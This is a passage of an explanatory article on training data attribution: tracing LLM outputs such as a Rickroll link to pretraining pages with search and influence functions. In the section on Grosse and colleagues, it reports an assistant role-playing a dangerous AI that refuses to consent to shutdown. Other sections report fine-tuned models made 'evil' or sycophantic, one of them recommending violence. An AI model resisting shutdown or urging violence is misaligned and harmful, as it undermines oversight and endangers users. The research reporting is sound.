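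The tester should then read a sample of the pages. A search returns a block of rows in the sorted index, and the tester can open the document behind any row. The tester should pick rows at random, because neighbouring rows have similar text after the code, and the first 400 might all come from one website's template. Each row is one copy of the link, so a page with 50 copies is 50 times as likely to be picked as a page with one.

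The tester can sort these pages into pranks, placeholder links in code, and sincere references such as articles about the song. With 400 random copies, each group's estimated share should usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Bots may need their own group. According to the social media analysts at Brandwatch, one Reddit bot had posted 18,000 Rickrolls since 2019, each disguised as a link to a forum. Some pages will belong in two groups, since a programmer who uses the Rickroll as a placeholder link is often joking too.

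If most uses of the link are pranks with false labels, that would support the idea that the model learned to use it almost anywhere because it was disguised as so many different things. A large share of placeholders would instead help explain why the model so readily produces the link when asked for code.

The last step is to compare the Rickroll's video code with equally common codes that have no joke attached. The tester can find candidates by sampling random rows from a search for "watch?v=", where common codes will turn up most often. The tester can then count each code and measure how likely OLMo is to write it after promising a video. If OLMo is no more likely to write the Rickroll code than the others, the code's frequency is enough to explain why OLMo writes it. If no other code is as common, the tester could plot probability against frequency and see whether the Rickroll is above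 the trend.

### Stock phrases and unguessable codes

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of a model's answer. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the researchers, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", but added that a connection made intuitive sense.

The connection between a model's answer and the text OLMoTrace matches to it can be very weak. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for his own conference biography. It wrongly said he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace matched one passage, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to a page about somebody else, and none of the documents he saw had anything to do with him.

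A closer match to the training data can be ambiguous too. Anthropic studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 and traced the answer to processes inside the model. Ai2 then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in its own training data, so models may simply be repeating it. But a model trained on an answer may still be able to work it out. Testing the model on similar sums that don't appear in the data would be more informative.

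A matching video code is much stronger evidence if search was off and the prompt contained no link. Even if the training data contained a billion different codes, a random 11-character string would match one of them only about once in 74 billion attempts.

The match still doesn't identify the page responsible, since the code may be on thousands of pages and OLMoTrace shows at most ten. Those ten may not be typical, because OLMoTrace looks for the longest match. For example, if the answer has a bracket and a particular word after the code, OLMoTrace will favour pages with the same bracket and word.

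Establishing a cause requires an experiment. In September 2026, Ai2 described an experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs of answers in which the preferred one encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, and then tested changes to the data. The analysis also found a change that hardly anyone would have thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

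Researchers could treat a bait link in the tuning data the same way, by removing it and repeating the tuning. If the pretraining data contained thousands of copies of the link, they would have to train a model from scratch without them, and could probably afford to do that only with a small model.

### Reworded pranks and private data

Exact search works poorly once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on pieces of code with renamed variables and functions. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a new name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the rival because each new name split a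 long match into shorter ones that many other documents also contained.

The System32 hoax would be similarly hard to trace. An assistant might say that deleting the folder is a safe way to free up space, without using any unusual phrase from the original posts. A search for "System32" would find those posts, but also warnings about the hoax and ordinary repair manuals.

Researchers can use public web archives as a rough substitute for private training data. infini-gram mini covers seven Common Crawl archives from January to July 2025, each with 2.4 to 3 billion documents. The Rickroll's share of YouTube links in those archives would give some idea of how common it is in other web text. However, developers filter the archives heavily before training, and these seven are too recent to have influenced the six models that produced the link in November 2024.

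## Influence functions applied to large models

Finding the Rickroll link on thousands of training pages doesn't show how much any of them contributed to a model's answer. Influence functions estimate each page's leave-one-out effect, which is how much the answer would change if the model were trained without that page. They need only one trained model, whereas measuring the effect directly for every page would mean retraining the model hundreds of millions of times. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and researchers first applied it to language models with billions of parameters in 2023.

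### Two gradients and a Hessian

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on a query q:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query is a prompt and the answer someone wants to explain, such as a request for a tutorial followed by the Rickroll link. L is the loss, the −log p penalty from training. The influence divided by the number of training examples is the estimated rise in the query's loss if the developer removed z. A positive influence therefore means that z made the answer more likely.

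∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. It is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(q) is the corresponding list for the query q. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a large positive total when the weight changes that would help the model predict z would also help it predict the answer.

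The Hessian, H, is a square table that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Removing one example hardly moves the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small movement would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the data, but it moves them further where the loss is flat. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking the gradient in sharply curved directions and enlarging it in flat ones.

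Including the Hessian can change which page ranks first. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), page A's is (10, 0) and page B's is (0, 1). Without the Hessian, page A scores 10 and page B scores 1. Dividing each entry in the pages' gradients by the corresponding curvature lowers page A's score to 0.1 and leaves page B's at 1, so page B ranks first.

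### The mean of five numbers

The simplest model has one weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Suppose its training data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, which is 2. Removing the 10 and retraining changes θ to 0.

The influence estimate avoids the retraining:

1. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x. For the 10, that is 2 − 10 = −8.
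2. The curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1 and H⁻¹ = 1.
3. Removing one of five examples changes θ by about 1/5 × 1 × (−8) = −1.6.
4. The estimated new value is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

The estimate is wrong because it follows a straight line. Suppose the 10 gradually fades out, counting as a fraction w of an example. The exact mean is then 10w / (4 + w), which is a curve:

| w | Exact mean | Influence estimate |
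|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.837 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.111 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The mean falls by 1.6 per unit of w at first and by 2.5 per unit by the end. The influence estimate uses the initial rate of 1.6 throughout.

The complete formula also includes a query. If the query is another 10, its gradient is also −8, and the influence is (−8) × 1 × (−8) = 64. Dividing by five gives an estimated rise in loss of 12.8. The loss actually rises by 18, from 32 to 50, so the estimate is in the right direction but too small.

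This error almost disappears with more data. For 999 zeros and one 10, the mean is 0.01, and the estimate after removing the 10 is 0.00001, when the true mean is 0. A single web page is a tiny part of a pretraining collection, so with large models the straight-line approximation is a much smaller difficulty than the Hessian.

### Substitutes for the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10^19 entries, or about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each, and inverting the table would be even harder than storing it. The inverse may not exist, because the loss can be completely flat in some directions, which would mean dividing by zero. In other directions the loss can curve downwards, because developers stop training before it reaches its minimum. Researchers therefore use a related table with no downward curvature and add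 a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that these changes also move the formula's result away from the leave-one-out effect.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. It needs little compute, but it wrongly ranks page A first. It also favours long or strange pages, which tend to have large gradients, unless the researcher scales every gradient to the same size.

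K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps an estimate of the curvature but treats each layer of the model separately. For each layer, it builds two small tables. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables have 17 million in total. A refined version, EK-FAC, uses another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction.

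TrackStar divides each entry in a gradient by the usual size of that weight's gradients, then uses a random projection to reduce the gradient to 65,536 numbers, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It estimates the curvature from these compressed gradients, using both training pages and queries. Including the queries reduces the importance of wording that they all share, such as "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every compressed gradient to length 1. A developer can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for any later query.

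Even with a perfect substitute for the Hessian, the formula requires the gradient of every training page, and computing those gradients takes about as much work as pretraining the model.

### Satire behind a joke about Justin Bieber

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The analysis included only the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the weights. The answers investigated came from an early Anthropic assistant, but the researchers calculated the influences using smaller models that had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern how a model learned to produce an answer during pretraining, and don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

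The researchers reduced the computation in two ways. For some queries, they used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages. This is fast, though it misses passages that share an idea with the answer but few of its words. For most of the study, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, and compressed dozens of queries to score them all in one scan. Those passages total about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data.

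In one joke query, a user claimed to have a condition that made true statements read as false, asked for false information, and then asked who the prime minister of Canada was. The assistant named Justin Bieber and credited him with making Nickelback the official government band. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 50 most influential training passages only shared words such as "Nickelback" with the conversation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles, and parodies of public figures and cartoon characters, including a passage about absurd border disputes between villages after Brexit.

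This is unusually direct evidence that satire from the web contributes to a large model's jokes, and that it can do so even when the satire and the joke share no wording. It is weaker evidence about unrequested pranks, because the user had asked for falsehoods. Nobody retrained the model without the satire to see whether the joke became less likely.

The same pattern appeared when the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one conversation it refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, almost all the most influential passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. For the smallest model, though, the most influential passage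 was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at an abstract level. This conclusion fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

### Copied strings and the order of words

When the query was a famous quotation, by contrast, the 100 most influential passages all contained nearly the same text, in models of every size. The influence came mostly from the upper layers, which are closest to the output, whereas for role-play more of it came from the middle layers. A memorised link should behave more like a quotation, and a sarcastic tone should behave more like role-play.

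However, a page can rank first and still have little influence. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. The top passage for an extract from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, a 57% increase. The top passage for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, an increase of less than 1%. Part of the gap is because the line is shorter, but book reviewers also quote it often, so one more copy adds little. The same is probably true of the Rickroll link.

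Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence depended heavily on word order. They wrote test passages about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Passages that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the sentence with the name, even when the wording varied. When the name came first, the influence fell to about the level of a passage that included the name but not the office. Reversing the order of English sentences and their Mandarin translations also sharply reduced their influence.

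A possible reason is that a model uses its lower layers to process text it has already received and its upper layers to predict what comes next, so what it learns about a name in one role may not carry over to the other. These tests measure small changes around the finished model, and full training could behave differently. If the result holds for links, a forum post that promises a tutorial and then gives the Rickroll address should do more to produce a false tutorial link than an article that gives the address and then explains the joke.

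### Pages that state a fact and pages that change an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored an entire pretraining dataset instead of a sample. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used TrackStar to score every passage against 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

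The researchers checked whether the top passages stated the fact, using mean reciprocal rank (100% if a correct passage always comes first) and the share of facts with a correct passage in the top ten. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a top passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The last column shows the average rise across the top ten passages, in percentage points.

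| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct passage in top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 68.7% | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 63.6% | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient similarity, not scaled | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to length 1 | 25.2% | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 33.8% | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer more. Scaling the gradients made a far bigger difference than estimating the curvature, which added only 0.16 points.

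A passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other passages mainly repeated the answer. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page that kept repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in", followed by a list that included English. A few results were noise, such as a page about a comics podcast that TrackStar returned for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

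The probability test adds a passage at the end of training, which isn't the same as removing that passage from the original data. It also depends on the finished model's gradients, as TrackStar does, so it may favour TrackStar.

The results for very common facts suggest that a Rickroll may be hard to trace. For facts with at least 10,000 occurrences in C4, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact less often than they did for moderately common ones. Some of these "facts" were badly formed questions, but Chang and colleagues also suspect that the model learns common facts early and has little left to learn from them by the end of training. The −log p penalty fits this explanation, because its push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token predicted with 99% probability gets a tenth of the push of one predicted with 90%. A page that helped teach the model the Rickroll's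 code could therefore look almost irrelevant to that code by the end of training.

### Opening dates and slopes

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how pretraining data influences factual answers and mathematical reasoning. Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. The researchers used EK-FAC to score how much each of 5 million pretraining passages, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced the answers. They then searched the 500 most influential passages for each question, the top 0.01%, to see whether any contained the answer.

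They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

These percentages don't measure how often the method failed. The researchers scored only a sample of the training data, so the passage that taught the model a fact may not have been in it. They also chose factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

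For maths, a passage that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence answers to problems of the same type with different numbers. The influential passages for calculating the slope of a line often explained the formula or applied it in code. Each influential passage usually had less effect than those for factual questions, which suggests that the models had learned the method from many examples. Ruis and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that the decisive passages were too rare to appear in their sample, but they think it unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

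A model may learn sarcasm more the way it learns to calculate a slope than the way it learns a fact such as an opening date. If so, influence functions could identify the kind of forum thread that encourages sarcasm, but no single thread would account for much of it. Ruis and colleagues didn't test this.

### Replacing the answer with a concept

The standard formula measures influence on one exact answer, which makes it hard to trace where the answer's tone came from. The gradient of a sarcastic reply about monitor cables reflects both the cables and the sarcasm, so the most influential pages may be sincere cable reviews. A sarcastic reply about printers could produce a completely different list of pages.

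Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. If a(q) is the activity of one layer as the model processes the query, and v is the direction that represents the concept, the formula becomes

concept influence = −∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that the training example strengthened the concept. For sarcasm, v could be a feature like the ones OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o. Cable reviews should then rank lower, since they do little to strengthen sarcasm.

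The standard influence formula is better for tracing a bait link because it uses the loss on the exact characters of the address. A concept direction for pranks would probably also respond to other jokes and to warnings about them.

To test the method, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as insecure code, wrong medical advice or faulty maths. They scored how much each example contributed to an "evil" or "sycophantic" trait, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about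 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high.

In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen model recommended violence to a user who had asked about revenge, and added remarks about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

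The extra precision adds almost no computing time, but both methods are slow. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. At that speed, scoring the 365 million passages in C4 would take more than 13 years on the same hardware.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut called Vector Filter. It multiplies the concept direction by the model's activity on each training example and needs no gradients, so it processed the same 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents in much the same way, and the shortcut has the same weakness as their search. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which made models more "evil" but did not look evil.

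On real conversations, though, the shortcut, Vector Filter, did best. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2 7B base model on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written dialogues of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions only when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. The advantage of Concept Influence is therefore clearest on synthetic examples, but people write most internet pranks. Neither test covered sarcasm.

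### Cheaper methods and closed models

Keyword search is the best method for finding stated facts in C4, but it is poor at finding hostile text. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) tested several methods on 10,000 chat examples, 66 of them toxic. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the toxic examples above the rest. A random order would score about 0.007.

| Method | Score | Time |
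|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | Not reported |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 23 minutes |
| LESS, a gradient method that uses a small set of added weights | 0.659 | 80 minutes |
| DataInf, which also estimates the inverse Hessian | 0.152 | 84 minutes |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 2 minutes, plus 4 for setup |

DataInf's low score suggests that using a bad estimate of the Hessian can be worse than using no estimate. Influcoder is a small separate model that learns to predict gradient similarities, so it is fast once trained. It works much less well on data unlike its training examples, so a version trained to find insults might not recognise fake technical advice.

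These methods are of little use on a closed commercial assistant because they need the model's weights and training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested replacing a hidden model with a substitute trained on the same data. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture, even if its size differed, but failed when the architecture was different. The tests also assumed the investigator had the full training set, which outsiders rarely have.

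An open model makes the problem easier. A researcher could use a search index to find every training page containing the Rickroll video's code, then calculate gradients for those pages and a random sample of others. Adding up the influence scores for pranks, code placeholders and pages about the song would estimate how much each group contributed to a false tutorial link. The researcher should repeat the calculation on snapshots from early in training, before the model had learned the video's code so well that the gradients for it almost vanished.

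## Influence functions tested where the source is known

Adding up the influence scores of pranks, placeholders and song pages would be informative only if the model learned the Rickroll link from the pages with high scores. Researchers usually can't check this because they don't know which pages were responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues set up cases where they did know. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without the sentences that matched a filter, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. The removed sentences should account for those answers, so a working influence method should rank them near the top.

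Nobody seems to have run a test like this on prank text. This one used grammar and facts, which are easier to filter.

### Four grammar patterns and a set of facts

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question was a pair of nearly identical sentences, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences by subtracting each sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the correct one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property in question.

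The table shows the best result from three influence methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) and how BM25 keyword search compared.

| Property | Correct and wrong version | Share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
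| Words such as "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | The same kind of pair | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammar patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, was weakest throughout. The percentages are hard to compare because a pattern that is common in the training data will fill more of the top ten by chance.

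The retraining check worked well for some patterns but less well for reflexives. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with words like "anymore" cut accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At 68 million tokens, removing reflexives raised accuracy on them by 3.6 points, so some of the questions that changed from right to wrong probably did so by chance. The researchers trained only one model per condition.

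Facts were harder to remove. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training data right, and it still got 17.3% right after filtering. Only 261 facts changed from right to wrong, and some changed from wrong to right. Without text about Warsaw, for instance, a model could stop choosing Warsaw as the capital of other countries and correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

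Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because the two versions differ only in a word like "himself", and searching for that word finds the right sentences. The Rickroll's video code can be searched for in the same way. Keyword search did badly on facts, partly because the subtraction left only the answer ("France") to search for. It improved a lot when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

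### Influential sentences without the pattern

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the question. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The roughly 22% that were fragments with no proper verb, such as a place and a date, look more like artefacts. The researchers attribute them to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

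Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such sentences matter by removing them. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by their influence on each of 15 grammar patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained the models from the same starting weights.

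For all 15 patterns and all five models, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 had picked lowered accuracy less. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the pattern in question and by 0.3 on the others. The largest losses deserve less weight, since they generally came from patterns the models had barely learned. On one of them, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

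This is the best evidence so far that influence scores can identify training text that matters. It also makes the low percentages in the first experiment less concerning. Sentences with the pattern never made up more than 34.1% of the top 60,000 in Dai and colleagues' rankings, but a sentence without the pattern may still have been a real cause. For a Rickroll, the equivalent would be pages that promise a video and link to something else. They don't contain the code, but they teach a model to start a YouTube address after a promise.

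Removing influential examples from fine-tuning data has been less successful. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the most influential 2.5%, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better, and better than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores had identified useful examples. The deletion result probably differs from Dai and colleagues' because these models were already pretrained, so deleting a few examples left most of what they had learned in place. A company that finds a bait link in its tuning data might do better to replace it with a good answer than to delete the conversation.

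### Do the methods agree?

The choice of method strongly affects which documents rank highest. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate model's comparison of meanings, and shared words. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only when one method compared words and the other compared meanings.

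Even that test was lenient, because the predictor could learn to reverse a ranking. The test also can't show which method is right, since nobody retrained a model to check.

All three experiments found that shared words and influence are different things. Keyword search finds text that looks like the answer, and gradient methods often pick out text with a similar structure. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody could exploit the disagreement between methods by choosing whichever one supports their claim. For example, a company that wanted to blame Reddit for a joke could probably find a ranking to support that.

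### The question that influence functions answer

The objections so far are practical, but there is also a theoretical problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the influence formula's estimates with real retraining and traced the difference to five sources:

1. Real retraining starts from random weights, but the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model. A neural network can settle on many different solutions, so the two needn't end in the same place.
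2. Damping the Hessian also holds the weights close to their current values.
3. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If they trained for longer without the page, much of the change would come from the extra training.
4. The formula follows a straight line where the real effect curves.
5. Software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions fairly accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the finished model would change if someone made it fit one page less well while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. For most networks, the influence estimate was at least ten times closer to this quantity than to the result of retraining.

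*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) argues that this is still useful for explanations, which are only meaningful if the model being explained stays much the same. But for the Rickroll, people mostly want to know whether the model would have learned the link without certain pages. The formula instead measures how much the finished model's recall of the link depends on each page. It also uses only the final weights, so, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

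Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because two runs on the same data produce different models. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and the effect of one page can easily disappear in that noise. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress this randomness and propose predicting how a page changes the range of possible models. They show that influence functions fit into that framework without the usual assumption of a single best solution.

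Measuring the range directly takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 short passages. For each of 50 random seeds, the test requires training one model on the full set and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 models to measure influence among 1,500 records.

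### Following the training run

Some newer methods avoid several of these problems by working through the whole training run rather than only the finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights and the data order, so that it measures influence on one particular model. It then works backwards through the run from the final answer, one update at a time. At each update, it calculates how giving an example slightly more weight would have changed the answer. The sum of these contributions is the exact slope that ordinary influence functions only approximate.

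To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% samples of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual changes in the model with the predicted ones. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%.

Explaining an answer this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single answer from a small image model, that was less than EK-FAC needed, but the total grows with each extra answer. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the total by running backward passes on weighted sums of many answers. They choose a few informative sums, each needing only one pass, and estimate the individual scores from those. Somebody who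 only wanted the average influence on a hundred sarcastic replies could get it from one pass.

Pretraining is a much harder case than fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on an 86-million-parameter model that learned arithmetic from scratch in *MathaMAGICal*. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies the gradient by more than 10^52, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size fixed the overflow, but the predictions then correlated at only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps on a slightly larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99.

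SOURCE, a method that needs less computation, divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that it helps most when a model hasn't converged or has gone through several stages of training, which describes nearly every assistant. But Lee and colleagues didn't have the computing resources to run it even on their small models.

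The formula also has to match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language models use AdamW, but many of these methods assume a simpler rule. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected this mismatch and raised the correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 in one GPT-2 experiment. For Llama 3.2 1B at the highest learning rate they tried, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Errors also built up over the training steps after an example, so a page from early in a long pretraining run would get the least reliable score.

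### One copy out of 91,000

Even a perfectly accurate method would give each copy of a popular prank a score near zero, and a simple counting model shows how near. Suppose a model gives the Rickroll a probability equal to its share of the links that follow a promise of a video:

p = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of Rickrolls and m is the number of other links. If n is 91,000, borrowed from the blogger's GitHub count, and p is 0.1%, as in the earlier invented example, removing one copy lowers log p by about 1/91,000, or 0.00001. The assistant would send the link once in 1,000.01 answers instead of once in 1,000. Removing every copy lowers p to zero.

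An obvious reply is to score the group. The standard way is to add up the members' scores, which takes hardly any extra work. The table shows how well that predicts the link's probability in the counting model:

| Copies removed | Actual probability | Prediction from summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 1% | 0.099% | 0.099% |
| Half | 0.050% | 0.061% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.037% |
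| All | 0 | 0.037% |

Adding up the copies' scores predicts the effect of small removals but not of removing every copy, which is the case that matters. Each score measures a copy's effect while all the others are still there, so the sum doesn't account for the far larger effect of removing the last few copies than the first few. MAGIC would have the same problem. Its excellent results came from random removals, and removing a random 1% of the data removes only about 1% of the Rickrolls, which is the easy case in the table.

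Part of the error comes from the logarithm. In this model, the scores of all the copies add up to a fall in log p of 1 − p, or 0.999. Reading that as "nearly 100% of the probability" gives the right answer here, but the same reading fails once the model has learned the link well. If only 1,000 other links compete after "dQw", p is 98.9% and the summed score is 0.011. That implies that removing all 91,000 copies would make the model about 1% less likely to finish the code, when in fact the model could no longer finish it.

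Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of examples, which is large when the two affect the model in similar ways. In six tests, all on small models, this predicted the effect of removing a group of examples better than simply summing their individual influences. A correction of this general kind can't fix the prediction in the extreme case. In the counting model with p at 0.1%, adding an exact second-order term raises the predicted fall in log p from about 1 to 1.5, so the prediction still leaves 22% of the original probability.

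Summing scores can also hide a group's importance. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a total near zero could mean that no member matters or that large effects cancel out. In Lee and colleagues' study, worked arithmetic problems had an average score near zero because some helped and others hurt. Yet when they deleted all the worked problems, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. Effects could cancel out in the same way among pages with the Rickroll's code, since a prank might make the link more likely after a false promise and an encyclopedia article might make it less likely.

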